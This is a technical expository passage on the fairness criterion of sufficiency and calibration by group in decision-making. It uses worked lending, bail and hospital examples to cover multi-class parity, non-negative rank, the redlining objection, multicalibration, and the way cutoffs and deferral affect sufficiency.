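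Grazioso and colleagues warn against a common way of merging labels, in which an auditor picks one label and treats all the others as "the rest". They trained a random forest, a type of model, to sort people into three classes and measured the results in ten test samples. Their metric for sufficiency, multi-class predictive parity, is the largest gap between any two groups, for any label, in the share of people assigned that label who really have it. On data about university students who dropped out, remained enrolled or graduated, the average gap between groups defined by gender and international status was 63 percentage points. When they used the same predictions but compared one label at a time with the rest, the gaps were 38, 53 and 33 points. On census data with sex as the group, the gap was 6.5 points, against 3.8, 4.6 and 3.9 for the comparisons of one label with the rest.

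For this metric, however, the lower figures follow from how they are calculated. Merging the other two labels doesn't change how many of the students whom the model expects to drop out actually do. The one-against-the-rest figure is therefore the gap for a single label, while the multi-class figure is the largest of the three gaps in each test sample. An auditor who checked every label and kept the worst result from each sample would get exactly 63 points. The size of that gap is also uncertain, since some of the four groups of students may be very small in each test sample, and taking the maximum over groups and labels picks out the noisiest comparison. The two-decision judge is better evidence for the warning, because the merged audit shows no gap there.

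With three labels, the metric is also weaker than sufficiency, as Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model predicts a violent offence for 100 people in each group and is right about 60 of them in both. In one group, the other 40 are 30 minor offenders and 10 non-offenders, while in the other they are 10 minor offenders and 30 non-offenders. The metric shows no difference between the groups for this prediction, but sufficiency fails. The metric also requires one decision for each label, so it cannot be used to assess a judge who has two decisions for three labels. Sufficiency, defined as Y ⊥ A | R, does not have this requirement.

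### Two decisions and an imperfect forecast

Real decision-makers do not know the outcome. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, assume that if a bank knew who would repay, it would lend to exactly those people, and that it uses estimated probabilities because it doesn't know. Some borrowers then default, and some of the people the bank refuses would have repaid.

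Because π = μp + (1 − μ)q, a group's base rate π is a weighted average of p and q. If the bank approves some applicants in the group and refuses others, and borrowers repay more often than refused applicants would have (p > q), then π must lie strictly between q and p. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also points out that, within a single group, q must be below the base rate if p is above it. Sufficiency makes p and q the same in every group, so p must be higher than the highest base rate of any group and q lower than the lowest, as Benger and Ligett show.

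Suppose 50% of group a and 30% of group b would repay a loan. To meet the test, a bank that lends to some applicants and refuses others in each group needs a repayment rate above 50% among its borrowers and below 30% among the people it refuses. It cannot do this if its forecast does not separate applicants that well.

The selection rate, μ = (π − q)/(p − q), now differs between the groups. With p at 70% and q at 20%, the bank must lend to (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 60% of group a and (0.3 − 0.2)/0.5 = 20% of group b. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the counts are as follows.

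| | Group a, repays | Group a, defaults | Group b, repays | Group b, defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank lends | 420 | 180 | 140 | 60 |
| Bank refuses | 80 | 320 | 160 | 640 |

The base rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the selection rates differ by 40. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows why:

μₐ − μ_b = (πₐ − π_b)/(p − q).

Since p − q is at most 1, the gap in selection rates is at least as large as the gap in base rates. The two are equal only if every borrower repays and no refused applicant would have. Each loan in place of a refusal adds p − q to the number of people in a group who would be expected to repay. If p − q is 1/2, it takes twice as many extra loans to account for a given gap in base rates as it would if p − q were 1.

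A less informative decision therefore produces a larger gap between the groups' selection rates. With the same base rates of 50% and 30%, sufficiency requires these rates.

| p | q | Group a | Group b | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 50% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

In the last row, p and q equal the base rates, and the bank lends to everyone in group a and no one in group b. The difference between p and q cannot shrink further, because selection rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points.

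These gaps are large by the standard of independence. *Classification* describes a relaxed form of that criterion, which requires the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, and notes that some writers connect it with American law on disparate impact. In the second row of the table, group b's rate is a third of group a's, and even if the bank had perfect foresight, it would be only 60% of group a's.

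The gap in loan rates, 0.6 against 0.2, is twice the gap in base rates because it counts loans rather than repayments. If the bank replaces each decision with its repayment rate, 0.7 for a loan and 0.2 for a refusal, the average in each group equals its base rate, which is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 in group a and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3 in group b. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if a score with any number of values is calibrated by group, its average in each group equals the group's base rate. The average scores then differ by exactly as much as the base rates do, however informative the score is.

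Two decisions are enough for a yes-or-no outcome however many groups there are, because every base rate lies between 0 and 1, and a single interval from q to p can contain them all. But the interval may have to be wider with more groups. If the bank in the example starts serving a third group in which 75% would repay, it can no longer keep p at 70%. Benger and Ligett note that exact sufficiency may fail more often in practice with more groups, because the same p and q must be achievable in every group.

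### The same argument with more labels

With three or more labels, a group no longer has a single base rate but a list of them, such as (60%, 30%, 10%) for group a. Write πₐ for this list, and v_r for the list of label shares among the people who received decision r. Under sufficiency, v_r is the same in every group in which anyone receives r. The law of total probability then gives

πₐ = Σᵣ P(R = r | A = a) × v_r.

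Each group's list of base rates is a weighted average of the same lists of label shares v_r, with the group's decision rates as weights. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their *convex hull*. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three points not on a line it is a triangle. Sufficiency therefore requires every group's base rates to lie in the convex hull of the lists v_r. For a yes-or-no outcome, the hull is the interval from q to p.

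The condition is also enough if the decision-maker knows each person's outcome and group. If πₐ is a weighted average of the lists v_r with weights wᵣ, the decision-maker can give decision r to people in group a with outcome y at the rate wᵣ × v_r(y)/πₐ(y). The people who receive r then have exactly the outcome shares v_r in every group.

Two points span at most a line, three at most a plane, and k points at most k − 1 dimensions. The number of decisions must therefore be greater than the dimension that the groups' base rates span. Groups with equal base rates form a single point, which has dimension zero, so one decision can be enough. Two groups with different base rates span a line, so they need at least two decisions.

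Two decisions are enough for the judge's original groups, even though there are three labels. The judge releases everyone who would commit no offence and detains everyone who would commit a violent one. The judge detains minor offenders at random, with probability 1/7 in group a and 3/7 in group b. With 700 defendants in each group, the expected numbers are as follows:

| | None | Minor | Violent | Total |
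| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group a, released | 420 | 180 | 0 | 600 |
| Group a, detained | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Group b, released | 280 | 120 | 0 | 400 |
| Group b, detained | 0 | 90 | 210 | 300 |

In both groups, 70% of the detainees would have committed a violent offence and 30% a minor one, while 70% of the people released commit no offence and 30% a minor one. Sufficiency therefore holds for all three labels.

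To satisfy sufficiency with two decisions, the judge has to ignore some of what they know and treat people with the same label differently. A minor offender in group b is three times as likely to go to detention as one in group a, so separation fails, whereas detaining every offender would have satisfied it. Minor offenders must also make up 30% of the people who receive each decision. The label shares of the two decisions must lie on the line through the two groups' base rates, and every point on that line has 30% minor offenders because both groups do. With two decisions, a judge who satisfies sufficiency can therefore separate violent offenders from non-offenders, but the decision gives no information about whether someone is a minor offender.

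If we add a third group, in which 50% would commit no offence, 10% a minor one and 40% a violent one, the judge needs a third decision, however they randomise. The new group's share of minor offenders is 10%, so it does not lie on the line through the other two, and no line segment contains all three. One decision for each label is enough, as it always is for someone with perfect foresight.

Even with enough decisions, a less well-informed judge may be unable to satisfy sufficiency. Suppose the judge relies on forecasts, and at each of the three decisions 60% of people have the label that decision is meant for and 20% have each of the other two. Any weighted average of these shares gives each label at least 20%. Group a has only 10% violent offenders, so it lies outside the triangle, and no rule with these label shares can satisfy sufficiency. This is the counterpart of the requirement that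 each base rate lie between q and p.

### Finding the smallest number

For someone who knows every outcome, the smallest possible number of decisions is the *non-negative rank* of the table whose rows are groups and whose columns are labels. Carlini and Rapallo (2009) study this rank in *Probability matrices, non-negative rank, and parameterizations of mixture models*. It is the smallest number of components needed to write a table of two variables as a mixture in which the variables are independent within each component. Here the components are decisions, and independence within each component is sufficiency. The ordinary rank, which allows negative numbers in the decomposition, is one more than the dimension that the groups' base rates span.

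Carlini and Rapallo report that the non-negative rank is at least the ordinary rank and at most the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. They also report that the two ranks are equal when the ordinary rank is one or two. Two decisions are therefore enough whenever all the groups lie on one line, however many groups and labels there are. With three labels, the ordinary rank always gives the number of decisions needed, because groups that don't lie on a line need at least three decisions, and three are enough when there is one per label. In the student data, a university with only two responses, such as offering extra support or not, could satisfy sufficiency for all three labels only if its four groups lay on a line.

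With four labels, the dimension count can be too low. Carlini and Rapallo give a four-by-four table that amounts to four groups, each split evenly between two labels: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. These groups are the corners of a square. They need four decisions, but the count is only three because a square is two-dimensional. Three decisions would have to form a triangle in the plane of the square that contains all four corners. Any such triangle has a corner outside the square, where every point of the plane has a negative share of some label. *On the Geometric Interpretation of the Nonnegative Rank* (2010) treats the general problem the same way, as a search for a shape with the fewest corners that fits between an inner and an outer one.

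The smallest number of decisions can depend on whether people can be divided into irrational shares. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Requires Irrationality* (2016) constructs a table of fractions whose non-negative rank is 5 if the components may contain irrational numbers, but 6 if they may not. If the table describes groups and labels, five decisions are enough in theory. But shares of a finite number of people are always fractions, so assigning decisions to actual people would require a sixth to satisfy sufficiency exactly.

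The number of labels is therefore only an upper limit. The number of groups is another, because a rule that gives each group its own decision always passes.

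## Can a rule pass without telling individuals apart?

Suppose a bank lends to everyone in group a, where 50% repay, and to no one in group b, where 30% would have repaid. All the borrowers are in one group and all the refused applicants are in the other, so neither repayment rate can be compared across groups, and the bank passes the test.

Under the *group-only rule*, R = A, the decision depends only on a person's group. The rule passes whatever the base rates are, because the decision already reveals the group. The bank would pass even if it lent to everyone in group b and no one in group a, although its borrowers would then repay less often than the people it turned away would have. It would fail if it lent to everyone.

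Benger and Ligett discuss the group-only rule in an appendix on degenerate cases, which are rules that give everyone in at least one group the same decision. Because of this rule, a decision-maker can always satisfy sufficiency, however little they know.

### A constant decision for one group only

Now suppose the bank has information that divides each group of 1,000 applicants in half. In group a, 80% of the better half and 20% of the worse half would repay, for an average of 50%. In group b, the figures are 50% and 10%, for an average of 30%.

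The bank could lend to everyone in group a and to the better half of group b. Borrowers then repay at 50% in both groups. Only group b has refused applicants, so group a has no rate to compare with their 10%, and sufficiency holds. This rule is not obviously unfair, since it amounts to lending to every applicant whose chance of repaying is above 15%.

The bank could also refuse everyone in group b and lend only in group a. It then passes only if the people it refuses in group a would repay at 30%, like those in group b. The worse half of group a would repay at only 20%, so to pass, the bank must also refuse some people from the better half, who have an 80% chance of repaying. If it refuses 100 of them at random, 180 of its 600 refused applicants in group a would have repaid, which is 30%.

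Benger and Ligett give the general condition for such mixed cases. When base rates differ, everyone in one group can receive the same decision while the other group receives both, if the first group's base rate lies within the range of the second group's scores. Sufficiency requires the groups to have equal rates at the decision they share. The first group's rate there is its base rate, and the second group's is an average of its scores, which must lie within their range.

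With the information in this example, a rule can pass only if it gives everyone in at least one group the same decision. If a passing rule gave both decisions to both groups, the repayment rate among people who received the better decision would have to be above 50%, the higher of the two base rates, in each group. But no one in group b has a chance of repaying above 50%.

### Group averages as scores

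A score can also pass without telling individuals apart. Suppose the bank gives every applicant their group's base rate as a score, 0.5 in group a and 0.3 in group b. The score is calibrated by group because 50% of the people who score 0.5 repay and 30% of those who score 0.3 do. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call this score "pathological" and use it to show that a calibrated score need not be a good predictor.

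The group-only rule applies a cutoff of 0.4 to the group averages. The table compares it with a rule that applies the same cutoff to each applicant's own chance of repaying. Each row represents 500 people.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Cutoff on own chance | Cutoff on group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group a, better half | 80% | loan | loan |
| Group a, worse half | 20% | refusal | loan |
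| Group b, better half | 50% | loan | refusal |
| Group b, worse half | 10% | refusal | refusal |

Under the second policy, which uses group averages, the bank lends to people with a 20% chance of repaying and refuses people with a 50% chance. Both policies make 1,000 loans, but 650 borrowers repay under the first and 500 under the second. Yet the second policy satisfies sufficiency and the first does not, because the first policy's borrowers repay at 80% in group a and 50% in group b.

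Group averages are the extreme case of a general result. Liu and colleagues prove that if Φ(X) is any summary of the available information X, however crude, the score E[Y | Φ(X), A] is calibrated by group. This score assigns each person the average outcome among people in the same group with the same summary. It is the group's base rate if Φ discards all of X, and the best available estimate if Φ keeps all of it. A lender who reads only the first line of each file can therefore satisfy calibration by group as well as one who studies the whole file.

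### The redlining objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use this fact to argue against calibration as a standard of fairness. They imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same zip code (an American postal district) default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes with more defaults. The bank scores applicants only by zip code. Its scores are calibrated by race, and it can cite them to justify refusing nearly all black applicants. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood.

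The bank never looks at anyone's race, and both races can receive every score. Suppose the repayment rate is 70% in the northern district and 40% in the southern one. Of 1,000 white applicants, 900 live in the north, and of 1,000 black applicants, 900 live in the south. If the bank lends only in the north, p is 70% and q is 40% for both races. Sufficiency holds for the decisions as well as the scores, but the bank lends to 90% of white applicants and 10% of black applicants.

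Suppose also that half the southerners of each race have good credit histories and repay at 70%, while the other half repay at 10%. The bank has turned away 450 black applicants who are as likely to repay as its average borrower. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this taste-based discrimination, the economist Gary Becker's term for giving up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. Becker's definition also covers a lender who loses the profit through ignorance, so the objection applies to a bank that left credit history out of its model.

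A decision-maker can also discriminate by ignoring information about the group it favours. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example in which all white defendants are labelled "average risk" and 20% of them reoffend, the same rate as among black defendants with that label. A judge who detains only people above average risk would then detain no white defendants, however dangerous some of them are. The paper adds that there is no evidence that organisations deliberately withhold information when they build risk scores. The example therefore shows that calibrated scores can be discriminatory, but not that those in use are.

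### Requiring both decisions in every group

We can exclude the group-only rule and the mixed cases by requiring that some people in every group receive each decision. Benger and Ligett impose this condition in their main analysis. The counterpart for scores is that the members of each group must not all receive the same score.

Suppose a yes-or-no decision satisfies sufficiency, both decisions occur in every group, and the groups' base rates differ. Then p and q cannot be equal, because if they were, the equation π = μp + (1 − μ)q would make every group's base rate equal to p. So within each group, people who receive different decisions have the outcome at different rates. The bank must therefore be using something that helps predict repayment among members of the same group.

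But the information a rule uses can be as crude as a zip code. The redlining bank approves and rejects some applicants of each race, so it meets the condition. A bank can also come very close to deciding by group alone. With base rates of 50% and 30%, p at 51% and q at 29%, it lends to about 955 of every 1,000 applicants in group a and 45 of every 1,000 in group b. A minimum selection rate for each group would rule this out, but sufficiency provides no basis for choosing that minimum.

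The condition also doesn't ensure that the bank has equally good information about each group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes a calibrated score that predicts every outcome in one population with certainty and carries no information about individuals in another. Requiring at least two different scores in the second population would exclude that extreme, but would still allow a score that gives nearly everyone there the average risk. The paper argues that such differences in information can harm a group even when the true risks have the same distribution in both.

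An auditor can measure part of this difference from the scores alone. If a score is calibrated by group, its mean squared error within a group is π(1 − π) minus the variance of the scores there. In group a of the lending example, the individual scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.09, which reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.16. If everyone gets the group average instead, the scores have no variance and the error stays at 0.25. But a small variance doesn't prove that the bank withheld information, because the group's outcomes may be hard to predict. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor needs to know what other information the bank could have used.

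### Why learned scores are often calibrated by group

A lender with no wish to discriminate will usually try to predict repayment as well as it can, and this tends to produce calibration by group as a by-product. The best possible score is r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the share of people with information x who repay. In any group identifiable from X, the members who score 0.7 may have very different files, but 70% of people with each of those files repay, so 70% of these members repay too. *Classification* states the general result that the optimal score is calibrated within every such group at once.

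A score learned from data is never exactly optimal. Liu and colleagues bound how far it can be from calibration by how far it is from optimal. For a score f, they define two gaps:

cal = E|f − E[Y | f, A]| and suf = E|E[Y | f] − E[Y | f, A]|.

The first is the average distance between the score and the actual rate among people with that score in the same group. The second replaces the score with the rate among everyone who has it. Let L(f) be the expected loss of the score, and L* the loss of the best score that uses both X and the group, E[Y | X, A]. Then

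max{cal, suf} ≤ 4√((L(f) − L*)/κ),

where κ depends on how one measures loss and equals 1 for squared error.

For squared error, the square root arises because the excess loss L(f) − L* is the average squared distance between f and the best score, and the average absolute distance is at most the square root of that. The calibration gap is smaller still, because it first averages the signed errors of people with the same score and group, and some of these cancel. Liu and colleagues also show that the square root is necessary by constructing a case in which n training examples give an excess loss of order 1/n but gaps of order 1/√n.

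If the excess loss is 0.0001, the bound on the average gap is four percentage points. For a single group, the bound is 2√((L(f) − L*)/(P(A = a)κ)), which grows as the group gets smaller. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, it is 20 points. A model can therefore be very accurate overall and still be badly calibrated for a small minority.

A low loss guarantees approximate calibration, but a rule can be well calibrated without a low loss. In the lending example, the group averages have an excess loss of 0.065, so the bound is above 1 and excludes nothing, even though the actual gap is zero.

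Experiments support the prediction. Liu and colleagues trained models on census income data and on records of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The scores were close to calibrated for many choices of group, including some that the models did not have as an input. The textbook reports the same for a random forest that predicts income in California, Texas and Florida. Its calibration curves were close to the ideal line for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

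### When the data do not reveal the group

L* is the loss of a score that takes the group as an input. If the group would help predict the outcome but the model cannot infer it from its data, the excess loss may remain large however much data the model has.

In a real example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, women usually pose a lower risk of violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex can overestimate the risk for women. If 40% of men and 20% of women with a certain record reoffend, and equal numbers of men and women have that record, the best score without any information about a defendant's sex is 0.3. That score is correct for the defendants as a whole but ten percentage points too low for men and ten too high for women, and training on more records would not change it. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and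 women for this reason.

According to the textbook, calibration by group generally fails when a model cannot detect the group. The exception is when the group adds nothing to the other information, so that Y is independent of A given X. If men and women with the same record reoffended equally often, a score based on the record alone would be calibrated for both. Removing the group from the data therefore doesn't harm calibration when other features reveal the group or when it doesn't matter for the prediction.

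### Multicalibration

A score that is calibrated for men and women, and also for older and younger people, may still be miscalibrated for older women. *Multicalibration* requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect against discrimination.

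Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, uses a hospital's risk score to explain why one cannot simply recalibrate each group separately. Suppose 400 patients score 0.3, with 100 in each row below.

| Patients | Share with the bad outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Older, from the clinic | 50% |
| Older, from elsewhere | 30% |
| Younger, from the clinic | 30% |
| Younger, from elsewhere | 10% |

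The score is right on average. The rate is 40% among older patients and 20% among patients from outside the clinic. An older patient from outside the clinic would score 0.4 if the hospital recalibrated by age and 0.2 if it recalibrated by clinic, but the correct score is 0.3. Here the hospital could treat the four rows as separate groups, but with twenty yes-or-no attributes there would be more than a million rows, most of them nearly empty.

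The original algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the predictions are wrong on average, corrects them, and repeats. If it corrects for age first, the scores become 0.4 for older patients and 0.2 for younger ones. It then finds that 50% of the clinic's patients at 0.4 have the outcome and raises their score, and further corrections bring all four rows to their true rates. The process must end, because shifting the scores of a share m of the population by their average error δ reduces the mean squared error by mδ², and this error cannot fall below zero. As *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes, multicalibration therefore need not make predictions less accurate, though it may make the model more complex.

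This gives a partial answer to the redlining objection. If the collection includes applicants with good credit histories, the zip-code score fails, because southerners with such histories score 0.4 but repay at 70%. The bank must use any information that the groups in the collection reveal. But an auditor can include only groups that can be identified from the recorded data. If neither the bank nor the auditor has credit histories, the zip-code score may pass.

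Small groups also get little protection from the usual measure of error. For each group g, with g(X) = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, multicalibration with error ε requires

Σᵥ |E[g(X) · 1{R = v} · (v − Y)]| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the values v of the score, and 1{R = v} is 1 for people who score v and 0 for others. The expectation covers the whole population, so a group that makes up 1% of it can never contribute more than 0.01, however wrong its scores are. To protect such a group, ε must be well below 0.01.

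Multicalibration takes a lot of data. Collina and colleagues proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) that the number of examples needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², because giving everyone the overall average is enough. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for ordinary calibration. For a fixed list of groups, the rate for multicalibration is still 1/ε², since one can divide the population into all combinations of the groups and estimate an average for each. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration is also harder than ordinary calibration when forecasts and outcomes arrive one at a time.

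It is less clear whether multicalibration is worth a special effort in practice. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports a finding by Hansen and colleagues that, on some benchmarks, standard calibration gave better multicalibration than setting aside part of the training data to multicalibrate the model afterwards. But in experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), minimising loss alone often failed to produce multicalibration, while a correction afterwards reliably produced it.

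The largest test so far supports the correction. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. It repeatedly trains decision trees to correct a model, with the model's latest prediction as an extra input, and needs a list of features but no list of groups. On 11 public datasets, it reduced the multicalibration error across a very large set of groups by 56% on average, compared with 10% for a standard calibration method and 1% for the original algorithm. When the researchers measured the error only on a short list of groups chosen in advance, the original algorithm reduced it by 36% and MCGrad by 54%. Much of the original algorithm's weakness in the first comparison may therefore come from having to work with a short list. In live tests at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed the existing calibration method on 24 of 27 models, but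 those tests measured overall performance, not calibration within groups.

Checking someone else's score can be harder than building a good one. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, Okoroafor proves that for some collections of groups, a learner can efficiently produce a multicalibrated score, but no efficient algorithm can even approximate the multicalibration error of a given score. The difficulty lies in finding one group whose errors are large when added up over all the score's values. A stricter measure, the swap error, takes the worst group at each value separately, and an auditor can estimate it efficiently given a good method for finding the worst group. The swap error is never smaller than the multicalibration error, so a regulator who finds a low swap error can accept the score as multicalibrated.

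## Why does a cutoff on a calibrated score break sufficiency, and what repairs it?

A bank with a score calibrated by group still has to decide who gets a loan, and it usually does this with a cutoff. If all mistakes are equally bad, the bank makes the fewest by lending to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. But such a rule usually fails sufficiency, even if the score is the best possible prediction.

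Suppose the bank's calibrated score has only three values, and each group has 1,000 applicants.

| Score | Group a | Group b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 600 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rates are 47% in group a and 35% in group b. The bank lends to everyone who scores 0.5 or more. In group a, 390 of the 600 borrowers repay, so p is 65%. In group b, 230 of the 400 borrowers repay, so p is 57.5%. Everyone the bank refuses scores 0.2, so q is 20% in both groups. The score satisfies sufficiency, but the decision does not, because p differs between the groups.

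The cutoff merges the scores 0.8 and 0.5 into one class, and the groups hold these scores in different proportions. Half of group a's borrowers score 0.8, but only a quarter of group b's do. Write S for the score and R for the decision, since we now need both. The positive predictive value in group a is then

pₐ = Σₛ s × P(S = s | R = 1, A = a),

an average of scores weighted by the group's own mix of borrowers. Someone who knows only that the bank approved a loan doesn't know which of the two scores the borrower had. The borrower's group is a clue to the score, and therefore to the chance of repayment.

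Benger and Ligett note that independence and separation don't have this problem. If a score satisfies independence, each score value is equally common in both groups. The share of a group at or above the cutoff is the sum of the shares at each of those values, so it is also the same in both groups. The same argument works for separation when applied to repayers and defaulters in turn. It also covers lotteries in which the chance of a loan depends only on the score. Sufficiency compares averages instead of sums, and merging classes changes the weights in those averages.

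A cutoff preserves sufficiency if the groups have the same mix of scores above it and the same mix below. If group b had 200 people at 0.8, 200 at 0.5 and 600 at 0.2, p would be 65% in both groups, although the base rates would still differ (47% and 38%). With the original numbers, moving the cutoff doesn't restore sufficiency. If the bank lends only to people who score 0.8, p is 80% in both groups, but the refused applicants now have a mix of scores, and q is 33% in group a and 30% in group b.

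### Repairs that treat the groups differently

The bank can restore sufficiency by using a different rule in each group. One option is to keep group b's rule and lower p in group a. The bank also lends to 120 of group a's 400 lowest scorers, picked at random. Of these, 24 repay, so group a now has 414 repayers among 720 borrowers, or 57.5%, as in group b. The people it still refuses all score 0.2, so q stays at 20%.

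The bank can also raise p in group b to 65% by lending to all 100 people who score 0.8 and to a random 100 of the 300 who score 0.5. But the refused applicants in group b then include 200 people with a 50% chance of repaying, which raises q to 27.5%. To match this q in group a while keeping p at 65%, the bank lends to all 300 people at 0.8, to 180 at 0.5 and to 40 at 0.2. Of these 520 borrowers, 338 (65%) repay, and 132 of the 480 refused applicants (27.5%) would have repaid.

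An even better pair is to lend to everyone who scores 0.8, and to three in seven of the people at 0.5 in group a but one in seven in group b. In both groups, 70% of the borrowers then score 0.8 and 30% score 0.5, while 30% of the refused applicants score 0.5 and 70% score 0.2. Because the mixes are identical, p is 71% and q is 29% in both groups.

The table compares these rules by accuracy, which is the share of all applicants who either get a loan and repay it or are refused a loan they would have defaulted on.

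| Rule | p | q | Loans in group a | Loans in group b | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 65% in a, 57.5% in b | 20% | 600 | 400 | 71.0% |
| Extra loans at 0.2 in group a | 57.5% | 20% | 720 | 400 | 67.4% |
| Raise p in group b, match q in group a | 65% | 27.5% | 520 | 200 | 69.8% |
| Same mix of scores in both groups | 71% | 29% | 429 | 143 | 71.0% |

The last rule is as accurate as the cutoff because it changes decisions only for people who score 0.5, for whom a loan and a refusal are equally likely to be right. But all three repairs widen the gap in selection rates, from 20 percentage points under the cutoff to between 29 and 32. They also require the bank to know each applicant's group and to give people with the same score different chances of a loan, which may or may not be morally acceptable.

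### What cutoffs alone can do

In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) studied what a decision-maker can achieve by applying cutoffs to a calibrated score with finitely many values. They allowed a lottery among people who score exactly at the cutoff.

If every group uses the same score values, a single cutoff can always equalise p trivially, by selecting only people with the top score. Canetti and colleagues construct a case with ten scores in which no other single cutoff works. One group is spread evenly over the scores, while in the other the number of people at each score is proportional to the score. At any lower cutoff, the second group's selected members are more concentrated at the high end, so their p is higher. If scores are continuous, even the trivial solution fails, because no one has exactly the top score.

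With a separate cutoff for each group, the bank can give all groups the same p, at any value between the highest base rate and the top score. This works because, as the bank gradually lowers a group's cutoff, choosing by lot among people at the cutoff, p falls without jumps from the top score to the group's base rate. By the same reasoning, the bank can equalise q at any value between the bottom score and the lowest base rate.

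Choosing a separate cutoff for each group may not equalize both p and q. Canetti and colleagues prove this with two groups that each have a base rate of 50%, so the difficulty doesn't come from unequal base rates. One group's scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, while the other's are bunched around 0.5 and so are less informative. With a common cutoff of 0.5 or higher, the bunched group has a lower p and a higher q. Raising its cutoff would raise p, but it would also increase the share of good prospects among the refused, raising q further. With a common cutoff below 0.5, the same conflict arises with the roles of p and q reversed.

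The bank can make two of the repairs by setting a separate cutoff for each group and holding a lottery among applicants who score exactly at it, but it can't reach the pair (65%, 27.5%) this way, because there it lends to some people in group a who score 0.2 and refuses others in the group who score 0.5.

Separate cutoffs can also favour the group that is already better off. In an example that Canetti and colleagues call "socially unsatisfying", low scores are most common in a disadvantaged group and high scores in a privileged one. A single cutoff gives the privileged group a higher p, so equalising p at 77% requires a more lenient cutoff for that group. The bank similarly makes extra loans at a score of 0.2 only in group a, which has the higher base rate.

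Someone who reads a score calibrated by group can ignore group membership, but these results show that this no longer holds once a cutoff is applied. The cutoff discards part of the score, and what it discards differs between the groups.

### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues propose that the decision-maker abstain in some cases. Each group gets two cutoffs. People scoring above the upper one get the positive decision, people scoring below the lower one get the negative decision, and those in between go to another process, such as a human review.

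The bank could keep its original rule in group a, where p is 65% and q is 20%. In group b, it would lend to everyone at 0.8 and to a random 100 of the people at 0.5, refuse everyone at 0.2, and defer the other 200 people at 0.5. In group b, p and q would then match those in group a. No rule that decides every case can achieve this pair, and the bank would defer only a tenth of all applicants.

Canetti and colleagues prove that two cutoffs per group can always equalise p and q among the decided cases if all groups use the same score values and there are at least two such values. One cutoff sets p and the other sets q. If the cutoffs overlap in some group, the decision-maker moves them apart until they no longer overlap, which can only raise p and lower q in that group, and then adjusts the other groups to match.

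Sufficiency among the decided cases doesn't guarantee it for everyone. Suppose a reviewer takes over the 200 deferred applicants, lends to the 100 who will repay and refuses the 100 who won't. Group b then has 300 borrowers, 77% of whom repay, against 65% in group a. Of the refused applicants, 17% would have repaid in group b, against 20% in group a. The final decisions fail sufficiency even though the reviewer made no mistakes. Canetti and colleagues write that "deferring does not fix unfairness, it only transforms it." Deferral may also harm the person deferred, for instance if the more accurate process is an invasive medical test.

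A more ambitious method defers people until the remaining members of each group have the same distribution of scores. The bank could defer 200 people who score 0.8 in group a and 200 who score 0.2 in group b. Each group then has 100 people at 0.8, 300 at 0.5 and 400 at 0.2. Any single cutoff now gives both groups the same p, q and error rates. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because deferral has also made the base rates equal, at 39% among the people who remain.

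The equality of error rates depends on leaving deferred cases out of the count. If the bank lends to half of a group's defaulters and defers the other half, its false positive rate is 100% among decided cases but 50% among all defaulters. Canetti and colleagues use the rate among decided cases because it requires no assumptions about what happens to deferred people later. They suggest that the rate among all cases may suit situations where the later process is very accurate.

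They tested both methods on COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The data covered 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. With two cutoffs for each race, they made p and q approximately equal while deferring fewer than 20% of the decisions. Equalising the score distributions required more deferrals:

| Whom the method defers | Share of all decisions |
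| --- | --- |
| Only black defendants | about 36% |
| Only white defendants | about 25% |
| The same share of each group | about 25% |

They suggest deferring within the smaller group. Matching the distributions takes a similar share of either group, about 60% of the black defendants (first row) or about 63% of the white defendants (second row), but the white group is smaller, so deferring there affects fewer people.

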